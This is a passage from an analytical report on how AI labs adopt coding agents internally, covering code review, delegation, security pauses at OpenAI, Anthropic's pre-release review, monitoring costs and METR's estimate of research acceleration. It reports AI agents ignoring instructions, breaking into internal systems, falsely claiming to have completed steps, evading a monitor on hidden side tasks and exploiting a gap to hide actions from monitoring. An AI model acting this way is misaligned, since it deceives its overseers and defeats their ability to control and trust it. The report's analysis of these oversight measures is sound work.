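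However, agents don't always follow written rules. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents in the Princeton-led experiment ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore and how long their papers could be. When documentation wasn't enough, Lopopolo's team turned the rule into an automatic check, with an error message that gave Codex instructions for fixing the problem. A cluster could similarly reject any job without a named owner or spending limit.

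Researchers who run many agents need to keep track of them. OpenAI reports that by June 2026, the heaviest 1% of daily Codex users within the company regularly ran more than 60 agent-hours each in a day. At that scale, two agents may launch the same experiment, or ten may fill a queue that a colleague urgently needs. The team needs a list of jobs with their purpose, owner and cost, and an alert when a job needs human attention.

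A gap in any of these five areas can stop a launch. Suppose the model never makes a mistake, and each requirement is in place for 80% of launches. If the gaps are independent, 33% of launches succeed (0.8 to the fifth power). With each requirement in place 95% of the time, 77% succeed. OpenAI reports that its agents completed 35% of launches on their own, but outsiders can't tell how many of the failures came from the model rather than its surroundings. OpenAI could find out by recording the cause of each failure.

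### The review bottleneck

When agents speed up some steps of a project, the remaining steps take up more of the total time. Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall gain:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. If 60% of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes 1 / (0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2 times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 46, and 40 of those are hours that AI didn't touch. Even if the other 60% took no time at all, the project would be only 2.5 times faster.

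Suppose that 15 of the 40 untouched hours are code review. Review's share of the project then rises from 15% to about a third. If AI's code also takes twice as long to review, because nobody on the team wrote it, the project takes 61 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.6. In 2025, some of Anthropic's staff said they needed extra effort to understand code they hadn't written, and one estimated that at least 70% of their work had shifted from writing new code to reviewing and revising it.

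By March 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each producing three times as much code as a year earlier. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) calls review a bottleneck and says that developers, including those at its customers, were skimming many changes instead of reading them closely. In June, Anthropic again called human code review a bottleneck and said its staff were coming up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than it could pursue.

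Anthropic responded with an automated reviewer, which it now runs on nearly every proposed change to its code. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to rule out false alarms and rank what remains by severity, but a person still approves each change. The share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. In one case the reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it.

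The reviews are cheap compared with laboratories' other spending on agents. One takes about 20 minutes on average and costs a customer $15 to $25. Lopopolo's engineers each merged an average of 3.5 changes a day, so reviews would cost about $50 to $90 per engineer per day. By comparison, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October.

It is less clear whether the reviews are good enough to replace human attention. Anthropic, which sells the tool, reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect, but this figure would miss any bad comments that they ignore. In a more informative retrospective analysis, the company found that an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chatbot site. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third is a real improvement.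 But the other two thirds would still have got through, and the published result doesn't include the number of false alarms the tool would have raised.

Preventing a third of incidents may also be too little to offset the growth in code. If engineers write three times as much code with the same number of serious bugs per line, they cause three times as many incidents, and a reviewer that prevents a third of them leaves twice as many as before. Anthropic would need better code or other checks to make up the difference.

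Lopopolo's team mostly took people out of code review. Engineers can review changes but don't have to, and Codex revises its work until the other agents reviewing it approve. The team estimates that it built the product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain is possible only if at least 90% of the work gets faster, so the engineers could hardly have kept reading all the code. The product's million lines came from about 1,500 changes, at 3.5 changes per engineer per day, which works out to more than 2,300 lines per engineer per day. The tenfold figure is the team's own guess, though, and no second team built the same product by hand for comparison.

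The team requires few checks before merging changes because it considers mistakes easy to correct and delays harmful. The same reasoning applies to the two small models in the data experiment. If an agent launches one of them wrongly, the team loses some computing time and starts again. But a mistake in a company's largest training run could waste weeks on thousands of chips, so laboratories will probably let agents launch small runs unchecked long before large ones.

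### What staff hand over unchecked

In everyday work, staff largely decide for themselves how closely to check an agent. Anthropic's study of its own employees is still the most detailed evidence on how they decide. It combined the August 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers with 53 interviews and an analysis of 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year. More than half of participants said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

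About half of the respondents answered posts in the company's Slack channels. The rest answered direct messages, which went to 207 people on 20 teams and had a 31% response rate. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to respond, and the answers weren't anonymous, so the survey may overstate how much staff trusted Claude. The answers are also coarse, because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offers only five bands for the share of work that people could delegate. The lowest band is 0 to 20%, so someone who checks every line would give the same answer as someone who hands over one task in six unchecked.

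In the interviews, people said they delegated work that was easy to verify, self-contained, boring or unimportant, and kept most of the design decisions. Many had started with simple questions and moved on to harder tasks. One engineer compared this to using Google Maps first for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute. Another said the biggest obstacle was a "cold start problem", because Claude lacked their knowledge of the team's code and explaining it took longer than doing the task. Better documentation would have let this engineer delegate more to the same model.

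Transcripts of Anthropic staff working with Claude show that they interrupted it less between February and August 2025. The longest chain of actions that Claude took without human input grew from about 10 to 21 in the average session, and the number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The transcripts don't show how carefully staff read the results afterward.

Later evidence suggests that staff hand over larger pieces of work, but it doesn't show that they have stopped checking it. In early 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was typing all his code by hand, without even autocomplete. By March 2026 he was giving AI experiments that had once taken him a week to code and getting them back after a weekend. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments* reports that he still wouldn't let it design a whole system. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно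 выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, researchers in OpenAI's November report still thought they were better than AI at judging the quality of code and data. One of them wasn't at all sure that people would stay better at knowing which ideas deserve attention.

A year after the survey, Claude led 26% of research and development work, according to Anthropic's index. People still approved that work, so the figure is not directly comparable with the survey's, and the share that staff hand over without any checking could be very small.

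The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* covers a survey of about 9,700 Claude users in general. The headline overstates the numbers in the article. About 33% said AI could handle 30 to 60% of their tasks, 14% said 60 to 90%, and 4% said all of them, so about half put the share at 30% or more. The question was about what AI could do, and people may still want to check work they think it can handle.

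Trust can lag behind reliability because it takes time to collect evidence. In the earlier example, a researcher should keep checking an agent's work until it succeeds about 96% of the time. To be 95% confident of that, she would need to see about 74 launches in a row without a failure (0.96 to the 74th power is just under 5%), which would take 37 weeks at two launches a week. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 about three months apart. At that pace, she would be on her third or fourth model before she had finished testing the first.

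Ten researchers who launch runs at the same rate and share their records would have the evidence in under four weeks. A shared log of what agents did and whether it worked therefore helps build trust as well as find faults. In practice, people don't demand formal proof, and they carry over some trust from one model to the next. But someone who relies only on their own experience may reasonably keep checking for months after the model has become good enough.

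Fortune (2026) reports that most users in OpenAI's research organization use agents less often and more hesitantly than a few heavy users do, though differences between their jobs may explain part of the gap.

Heavy use may eventually make checking harder. A security engineer at Anthropic recalled a proposal from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way" and that only an experienced person would have recognized as a problem. Several employees worried that they were losing this kind of skill because Claude now did the work that had taught it to them. Some occasionally worked without Claude to stay in practice.

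### The decline of human technical support

Agents can also fit into a laboratory's work fairly quickly. The drop in OpenAI researchers' requests for human technical support, mentioned earlier, happened within 2026. Fortune reports that several teams have stopped holding office hours, but OpenAI mentions only one, which wanted to spend the time on other improvements to its systems.

Troubleshooting needs much less preparation than launching a run. To explain why a job crashed, an agent mostly has to read logs, code and documentation, so it needs few permissions. The researcher can try the suggested fix, often see within minutes whether the job runs, and ask a colleague if it doesn't. OpenAI's agents succeed at technical questions about twice as often as at launching runs. The change took at most eight or nine months. It may have taken much less, but OpenAI doesn't say when the team ended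 its sessions.

In the summer of 2025, one Anthropic employee reported sending 80 to 90% of their questions to Claude and the rest, which needed more context, to colleagues. When an engineer answers a question in a public channel, colleagues and agents may be able to find the answer later. If researchers instead get most of their answers in private sessions with an agent, someone has to make sure that new solutions are still added to the documentation.

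### Agents that do their own integration

Agents can do some of that work. On Lopopolo's team, Codex wrote the first version of its own instruction file. When it struggled with a task, the engineers worked out which tool, rule or document was missing and had Codex add it. Another agent regularly looks for documentation that no longer matches the code and proposes corrections. The engineers used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor AI code. Background agents now do much of this, and a person can review most of their fixes in under a minute.

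Agents at Anthropic have also begun to pick up work without a new request each time. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, Claude Code's product manager, Cat Wu, set out to fix a problem that a user had reported and found that a colleague's Claude had already fixed it. The colleague had scheduled Claude to look for feedback that nobody had answered within 24 hours and propose a solution.

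How much this shortens the delay depends on what the preparation consists of. Suppose a laboratory preparing for agents that launch training runs needs six weeks to write tools, tests and documents, and another four to collect what experienced staff know and agree on permissions. If agents make the first part five times faster, the total falls from ten weeks to 5.2. Amdahl's law applies again, so the total can't fall below four weeks, however fast agents do the first part.

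A new model can use most of the harness built for the previous one. This may be one reason OpenAI's engineers took eight months to move half of their AI use to Codex, while staff at both companies seem to have adopted new models within weeks. A laboratory that has already built the tests and permissions for launching runs may only need to check whether the new model passes.

Progress elsewhere may be slower, though. Lopopolo warns that others shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment. His team also started with an empty codebase, so it could impose a strict structure from the beginning. Codex tends to copy whatever patterns it finds, including bad ones, so it might make an old and messy training system worse. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Martin Fowler's software engineering site, argues that harnesses try to make developers' experience explicit but "can only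 go so far", and that a good one directs human input to where it matters most.

The tests are one such place, because an agent that misunderstands an experiment may write a test that confirms its misunderstanding. In the data experiment, it might think that the cleaned data should replace only half of the old data, set up the run that way and write a test that passes. A researcher would need to read that test, even if she reads nothing else.

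A person also has to approve changes to an agent's permissions. An agent could draft a rule that lets it use 64 chips instead of eight and compile a record of its launches so far. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own research systems in July, the person approving the rule would probably want to see a long record first.

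## Who gets access: security limits and compute

Researchers can hand work to a model only if their company lets them use it on the systems the work requires and gives them enough chips to run it. Trust, tests and documentation take months to build up, but a company can withdraw access in an afternoon, as OpenAI did several times in 2026.

### Anthropic's 24-hour review

Until early 2026, Anthropic let its staff use a new version of a model, including in coding agents such as Claude Code, as soon as tests during training suggested that it was ready. Claude Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic kept it out of these tools until after the 24-hour review mentioned earlier. The model's system card describes what Anthropic did during the review.

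Only a small testing group had access to the model. Specialists in security, alignment (making models behave as intended) and interpretability (working out what happens inside them) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of prompts that staff had sent to coding agents, checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal some of the company's most sensitive data. Research leaders then reviewed a single recommendation and lifted the block.

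The testers found no sign that the model had coherent goals of its own, and it refused to help with theft even under pressure. They also found that it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had made up. It was better than its predecessor at carrying out hidden side tasks undetected by a monitor.

One day adds almost nothing to an adoption delay, since Anthropic's staff had the model for six weeks before its announcement. But a day is too short to find rare problems. When Anthropic later monitored the model's behavior during staff use, it found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 responses, testers need about 30,000 responses (the chance of missing it in all of them is 0.9999 to the 30,000th power, or about 5%). Clearly dishonest behavior turned up in fewer than one in 500,000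 responses, so the same chance of seeing it would require at least 1.5 million. These responses would also have to come from long and varied working sessions, which Anthropic found hard to simulate. It made its most worrying discoveries only after staff had started to use the model.

A longer review would have helped somewhat, but two weeks of review would have used up a third of the staff's six-week head start. A small group of testers would also still have tried fewer kinds of work than the whole company does. A laboratory could instead give a model to 5% of its staff, then to 25%, and review the records before giving it to the rest. The first users would get the model as early as they do now, and their colleagues perhaps a week or two later.

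Anthropic said that it would repeat the review for future models, rehearsing it first on an earlier version and running more tests inside the tools that staff use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important detail that others had overlooked. It also cites Anthropic's statement that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model, so the versions that staff get first may also behave the worst.

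Staff also gave the model more freedom as they came to trust it. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic says it came to use the model broadly, "often with greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than it had allowed earlier models. Affordances here are a model's tools and permissions.

### OpenAI's restrictions in 2026

OpenAI restricted its own use of new models at least four times in 2026, because its agents had done things nobody had authorized and because there was early evidence that GPT-6 Astra had dangerous hacking abilities.

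| Start | What OpenAI restricted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Before July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | Limited access returned several weeks before 20 July |
| 20 July | The container service for training, and frontier models that could run code or go online in research clusters | Work resumed in stages, under tighter limits |
| 7 August | Astra, which could run only on higher-security systems | Many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August |
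| 20 September | Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models with tools | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |

The model in the first row could work on a hard problem for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) points out that this persistence also gives a model more chances to do something unwanted. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, and restored limited access. According to IT Brief UK, the first version of the new controls was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI later adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Until then, staff presumably found the model less useful because the interruptions kept it from working unattended overnight.

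The July shutdown affected far more people. Teams had to rearrange their work before they could train models in the restored container service (a container is a sealed-off space on a computer in which a program runs). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. The company reopened a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one by one.

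OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. Anthropic, by contrast, saw no need in mid-August to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

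From 7 August, OpenAI required its strictest safeguards for any work involving Astra. Many teams first had to move their training runs and tests to systems that met the new standard. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work, so for a while safety researchers may have been able to run experiments on Astra while other teams had to wait.

OpenAI's September pause covered internal use of its frontier models as well as training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on the models and began using them internally again on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident behind the pause to 2 September, which is probably a slip for the 20th. When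 training resumed, the frontier models no longer had internet access.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defenses and then fixed the flaws they found, though others may remain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several more in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched all of those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. More pauses seem quite likely.

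Eleven days or two weeks is short compared with the eight months OpenAI's engineers took to move half of their AI use to Codex. But the restrictions apply to the newest models, which staff may get only a few weeks before the public does. If staff get a model six weeks early, as they probably did with Astra, an 11-day pause takes up about a quarter of that lead.

### Use can fall while capability rises

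In the imagined laboratory, agents launched 55% of training runs in June. Suppose that after a security incident in July, the company stops letting agents submit jobs, apart from a few small tests. In August it finishes a better model. In September it lets agents submit jobs again, but only if a person approves each one.

| | June | July | August | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model's success rate at launching runs | 90% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
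| Share of runs that agents launch | 55% | 5% | 5% | 40% |

The best model was more capable in September than in June, but someone who saw only the second row might think that the models had become much worse in July and had not fully recovered by September. This is a problem for any rule that relies on usage. The adoption delay at the 50% level is still five months, because the laboratory had already passed that level before the ban. If the ban had come in April instead, it would have lengthened the delay by roughly the duration of the ban, plus the time people needed to return to their earlier level of use.

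Losing the newest model can also make staff stop using agents for some tasks, even if they keep the previous model. The researcher in the break-even example has a threshold of 65%. If she loses a model that succeeds 70% of the time and is left with one that succeeds 60% of the time, she goes back to doing the task by hand.

OpenAI's published figures show no obvious dip in use over the summer. In mid-August, while the July and August restrictions were in force, its research organization was using agents more than three times as heavily as before June, so the restrictions seem to have mainly affected training runs and tests.

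The September pause is a better test because it included internal use. Even so, the median researcher's use rose from just over $600 a day in mid-August to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. If the September figure is an average over the whole month, and the median researcher used no agents for the last 11 days, use on the other 19 days would have been about $2,370 a day. Almost the entire rise in October would then come from the end of the pause. A complete stop is unlikely, since the pause applied only to the most capable models and people could probably switch to others. But some of October's growth may well have been a return to normal, and daily figures for each model would show how much.

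### What monitoring costs

A laboratory can give staff more freedom to use a model if it can catch the model's mistakes quickly. In OpenAI's new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a serious security violation seems likely, the system pages safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within half an hour that it was a false alarm.

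OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever models at or above the level of Sol, an older model, use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. On 7 August it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools, which presumably includes researchers' use of Astra as a coding agent.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring agents takes roughly 20% as much compute as running them, though this varies a lot between workloads. A laboratory with enough chips for 100 unmonitored agents could therefore run about 83 monitored ones (100 divided by 1.2). In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fits a trend to OpenAI's figures for researchers' use of agents. If use doubles every month, running one sixth fewer agents would set it back by only about eight days.

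Monitoring in stages takes much less compute than investigating everything. Suppose that the first detectors add 5% to the agents' compute and flag 3% of all activity, and that investigating flagged activity takes five times as much compute as producing it. Monitoring then adds 20% in total (5% plus 5 × 3%). If the detectors flagged 6%, it would add 35%. If the investigators had to examine everything, monitoring would take more than five times as much compute as the agents themselves. A laboratory therefore has a strong reason to reduce false alarms, beyond the annoyance they cause its staff.

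That annoyance is probably small at Anthropic, which reports that about one agent action in 47,000 is blocked. If an agent takes around 45 actions an hour, as the earlier rough calculation for Anthropic suggested, it would be blocked about once every 1,000 hours. A researcher whose agents ran for a combined 46 hours a day, the October average at OpenAI, would see a block roughly every three weeks.

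A low rate of blocked actions may mean that the agents rarely attempt forbidden actions, or that the monitors miss them. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's systems found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Testers can distinguish the two explanations by planting forbidden actions in a sample of sessions and counting how many the monitors catch.

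Security measures also take up people's time. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that documented weekly working time on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September, an increase the company attributes partly to the events of July. OpenAI says that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It doesn't quantify the delays, and they may well have set research back more than the 20% of compute did.

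### Competition for chips

Staff with full permission to use a model still need chips to run it. A laboratory has a limited number of chips at any one time, and those running agents for researchers can't also be used to train new models, run experiments or serve paying customers. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" for progress and says it may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

The dollar figures for researchers' use of agents don't measure this cost, because OpenAI bases them on the list prices that customers pay. Suppose a researcher's agents use $1,000 worth of tokens at list prices, and that the company spends $400 on chips and electricity to produce them. What the company gives up depends on what else the chips would have done:

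- If they would have stood idle overnight, it loses little more than the electricity.
- If it had to turn away customers, it loses up to $1,000 in revenue.
- If they would have run an experiment, it loses whatever the experiment would have taught its researchers, which might be nothing or might be worth far more than $1,000.

A laboratory can lower the real cost of running agents without changing the list-price figure, for example by running them at night, when customers need fewer chips. Giving agents priority over a large training run may raise the real cost by delaying the laboratory's next model, and the list price of the agents' tokens would be a poor measure of the cost of that delay.

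At the recent pace of growth, agents would soon need more chips than laboratories have. If agents used 3% of a laboratory's chips today and their use doubled every month, they would use 48% after four months and nearly all of them after five. Emberson's trend is in dollars at list prices, so chip use might grow more slowly if new models need less computing per dollar of tokens. Laboratories are also adding chips, but neither factor is likely to offset monthly doubling for long.

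A laboratory that runs short of compute would have to ration it. It could give each researcher a quota, give training runs priority over agents, or reserve the largest model for difficult work and send routine jobs to a smaller one. Use would then level off even though the models could do more and staff wanted to use them more. The remaining adoption delay would last until the laboratory got more chips or decided that agents were a better use of the ones it had.

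Agents also increase the demand for compute by launching experiments. An agent may use a few dollars' worth of tokens to write and launch an experiment that occupies hundreds of chips overnight. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI sees a correlation with the adoption of Codex, but it also had much more compute than in 2025. If experiments use most of the chips, a shortage of compute may limit the experiments a laboratory's agents can run long before it limits the number of agents.

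Companies can also move resources between products. eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset*, drawing on reporting by TIME, says that OpenAI began winding down side projects, including its video app Sora and its Atlas browser, and shifted resources to Codex. This was a commercial decision, and it is unclear whether researchers got any of the freed chips for their own agents.

### What researchers would give up

In the survey mentioned earlier, OpenAI asked its research staff to weigh agents against chips directly. The median answers, 30% of a team's compute or, separately, 40% of its headcount for three months of frontier coding agents, sound dramatic, but the gain they imply may be fairly modest. Economists often describe production with a formula of this kind:

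output = g × C^a × S^(1−a)

where C is the team's compute, S is its staff, and a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. Agents multiply output by g, which is 1 without them. If a team keeps its agents and loses 30% of its compute, its output is multiplied by g × 0.7^a. If it loses 40% of its staff instead, its output is multiplied by g × 0.6^(1−a). At the most that the median respondent would give up, the team should be exactly as productive as it would be with all its compute and staff but no frontier agents, so both expressions equal 1. Solving the two equations gives a of about 0.59 and g of about 1.23. The two medians are therefore consistent with each other if agents make a team about 23% more productive.

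The formula is crude, and it assumes that a team can partly make up for lost chips with people, and for lost people with chips. If output depended on compute alone, losing 30% of it would reduce output by 30%, and the first answer would imply a gain of 43%. A three-month period may also understate the damage from losing colleagues, since a team can postpone training new staff or fixing old code for that long. It is also unclear whether respondents imagined working with older agents or with none. The gain over older agents would be smaller.

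A laboratory can't use the 30% to decide how many chips to give to agents, because the figure reflects the value of all the agents together, and the last few may be worth much less than the rest. Suppose a team has 100 chips and runs agents on 20 of them. The agents on the first ten chips do as much as 25 chips' worth of experiments would, and those on the second ten do as much as five would. The team would be right to say that its agents are worth 30 chips, but it would still gain by moving the second ten chips back to experiments.

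Respondents also judged from their own team's point of view and had no particular reason to consider customers, who pay for the company's chips and compete for them. A more useful survey would ask researchers how they would divide an extra hundred chips between agents and experiments. OpenAI could also give some teams more chips for agents and others more for experiments, then compare what they achieve.

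### Where the chips went after 7 August

The August restrictions provide some evidence of how a laboratory uses its chips when it can't use them as planned. OpenAI compared chip allocations across models in its reinforcement-learning workloads, which are training runs and experiments. In the week after 7 August, the allocation to Astra-class models, which had already declined after 20 July, fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that fall. The figures don't measure how much staff used coding agents.

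These percentages also show roughly how the chips were divided. If 17.2% of the other models' chips equals 85% of 59.2% of Astra's, the other models initially had about 2.9 times as many chips as Astra. Astra's share of the total therefore fell from about a quarter to just over a tenth, while the total shrank by about 2%.

OpenAI concludes that researchers moved some of their training and experiments to other models, and says anecdotal reports from researchers agree with this. That is plausible, but the other models' allocation might have risen anyway. Teams had spent the previous weeks adapting their work to the restored container service, and some may have been ready to start again in the second week of August. OpenAI could test this by checking whether the other models' allocation was already rising before 7 August, and whether it rose faster in teams that had lost access to Astra.

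The fall in Astra's allocation is also hard to interpret because the weeks before 7 August were unusual. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips used for Astra-class experiments went to testing the new safety and security measures. Part of the 59.2% fall may therefore be due to the end of those tests.

If researchers did switch, the restriction slowed work on Astra without freeing many chips, and other models got more training than they otherwise would have. Similarly, staff who lose access to the newest model may run just as many coding agents on an older one, in which case total agent hours would hardly change even though the agents were less capable. Separate figures for each model would show the switch.

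The restrictions may also have held back research, even though the total number of chips in use stayed nearly constant. Researchers could have used those chips for other models before 7 August but chose Astra, so they presumably expected to learn less from the experiments they ran instead. The number of chips in use doesn't measure how much less.

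## From use to faster research

Even if agents speed up research from the first day, the effect can take most of a year to show in a laboratory's models. Suppose an agent writes the filter for the data-cleaning experiment in March, and the team compares its two small models in April. In May the research leads decide to use the cleaned data in the next large model, which trains through June and July. Its test scores arrive in August, five months after the agent wrote the filter. The agent may also be the reason the team tried the idea at all. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

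It then takes time to tell a faster pace of progress from one unusually good model. Anthropic scores its models on AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Up to Claude Opus 4.6, the best score rose by about 13.6 points a year, or 1.1 a month, according to a line that Anthropic fitted to eight models. If the pace suddenly doubled, new models' scores would rise above that line by an additional 1.1 points each month. If chance alone can put a model three points off the line, the doubling would go undetected for nearly three months. An increase to 1.3 times the old pace would add only a third of a point each month and go undetected for about nine months.

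Adding the five months of research and training gives roughly 8 to 14 months between heavy use and a visible effect. Both the five months and the three points are guesses, so this range is only a rough estimate.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence on the actual pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which produced the twofold estimate mentioned earlier. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal records of benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of training methods, computing power, headcount, code output and spending on agents. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic withheld a few items it considered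 too sensitive.

In METR's main analysis, AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's simpler statement that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also varied its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The choice matters because Anthropic's best models now answer nearly every question on some benchmarks. On a logistic scale, going from 95% to 98% correct counts more than twice as much as going from 50% to 60%. On a scale that gives less weight to the last few questions, the same models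 would seem to be improving more slowly.

When the analysis includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR says this could be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The final judgment of "around twice" is therefore based on more than the index, and METR's team didn't fully agree on it.

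Anthropic removed much of the other evidence from METR's report, which is about 100 pages long, including estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a laboratory gets from the same computing power) and details of possible bottlenecks. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster.

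That is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods, but a weaker one for hiding how fast the total improved, since a rival would learn little from one number per quarter.

METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticizes redactions. These facts don't suggest that METR inflated the estimate, but outsiders have to take a lot on trust.

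### Models the public hasn't seen

By Anthropic's calculation, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old trend line, which put it about five months ahead of schedule. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out soon afterward, was only one point above the line. So Mythos Preview might have been a one-time jump, perhaps because it was an unusually large model, after which progress went back to normal. It might also have been the first clear sign of a lasting change. The two explanations predict almost the same score for Mythos Preview and very different scores for the best models that followed:

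| Points above the old line | One-time jump | Pace doubled in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 5.8 | about 5 |
| July 2026 | 5.8 | about 10 |
| October 2026 | 5.8 | about 14 |

Anthropic had not yet released the models that could best distinguish a single jump from a lasting change. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. thezvi concedes that one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos based on public models alone. Including the newest internal models raised the estimate from the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 to METR's 1.9, and made a lasting change the more plausible explanation.

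An unreleased model has no release date, so METR plots it at the date when most of Anthropic's employees could use it. This is sensible if the other models are dated the same way. Staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement, so a chart that used release dates for older models and an internal date for the newest could show a year of progress as taking 46 weeks, overstating the pace by about 13%.

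### AI's share of the speed-up

A faster pace can have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, but one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff didn't agree on how much to credit AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Its rough figure of 80% for AI's share applies to October 2026, when AI was still mostly assisting people.

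New training methods may also explain the faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI capability and compared how well they predicted later data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models can't be the whole explanation for Anthropic, because the first ones appeared well before October 2025. But a change in training methods across the industry can speed up progress whether or not researchers use agents.

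If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. At the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, the same share gives 1.24 and 2.6. This distinction helps when reading Anthropic's own estimates, some of which concern AI's contribution and others the total pace:

| Estimate | 2026 | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, AI's contribution | August | under 2 |
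| METR's calculation from the private version | August | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | September | at least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | Autumn | 1.7 |
| METR, benchmark scores | October | 1.9 |

The August report said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. The public wording was consistent with this, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section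 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

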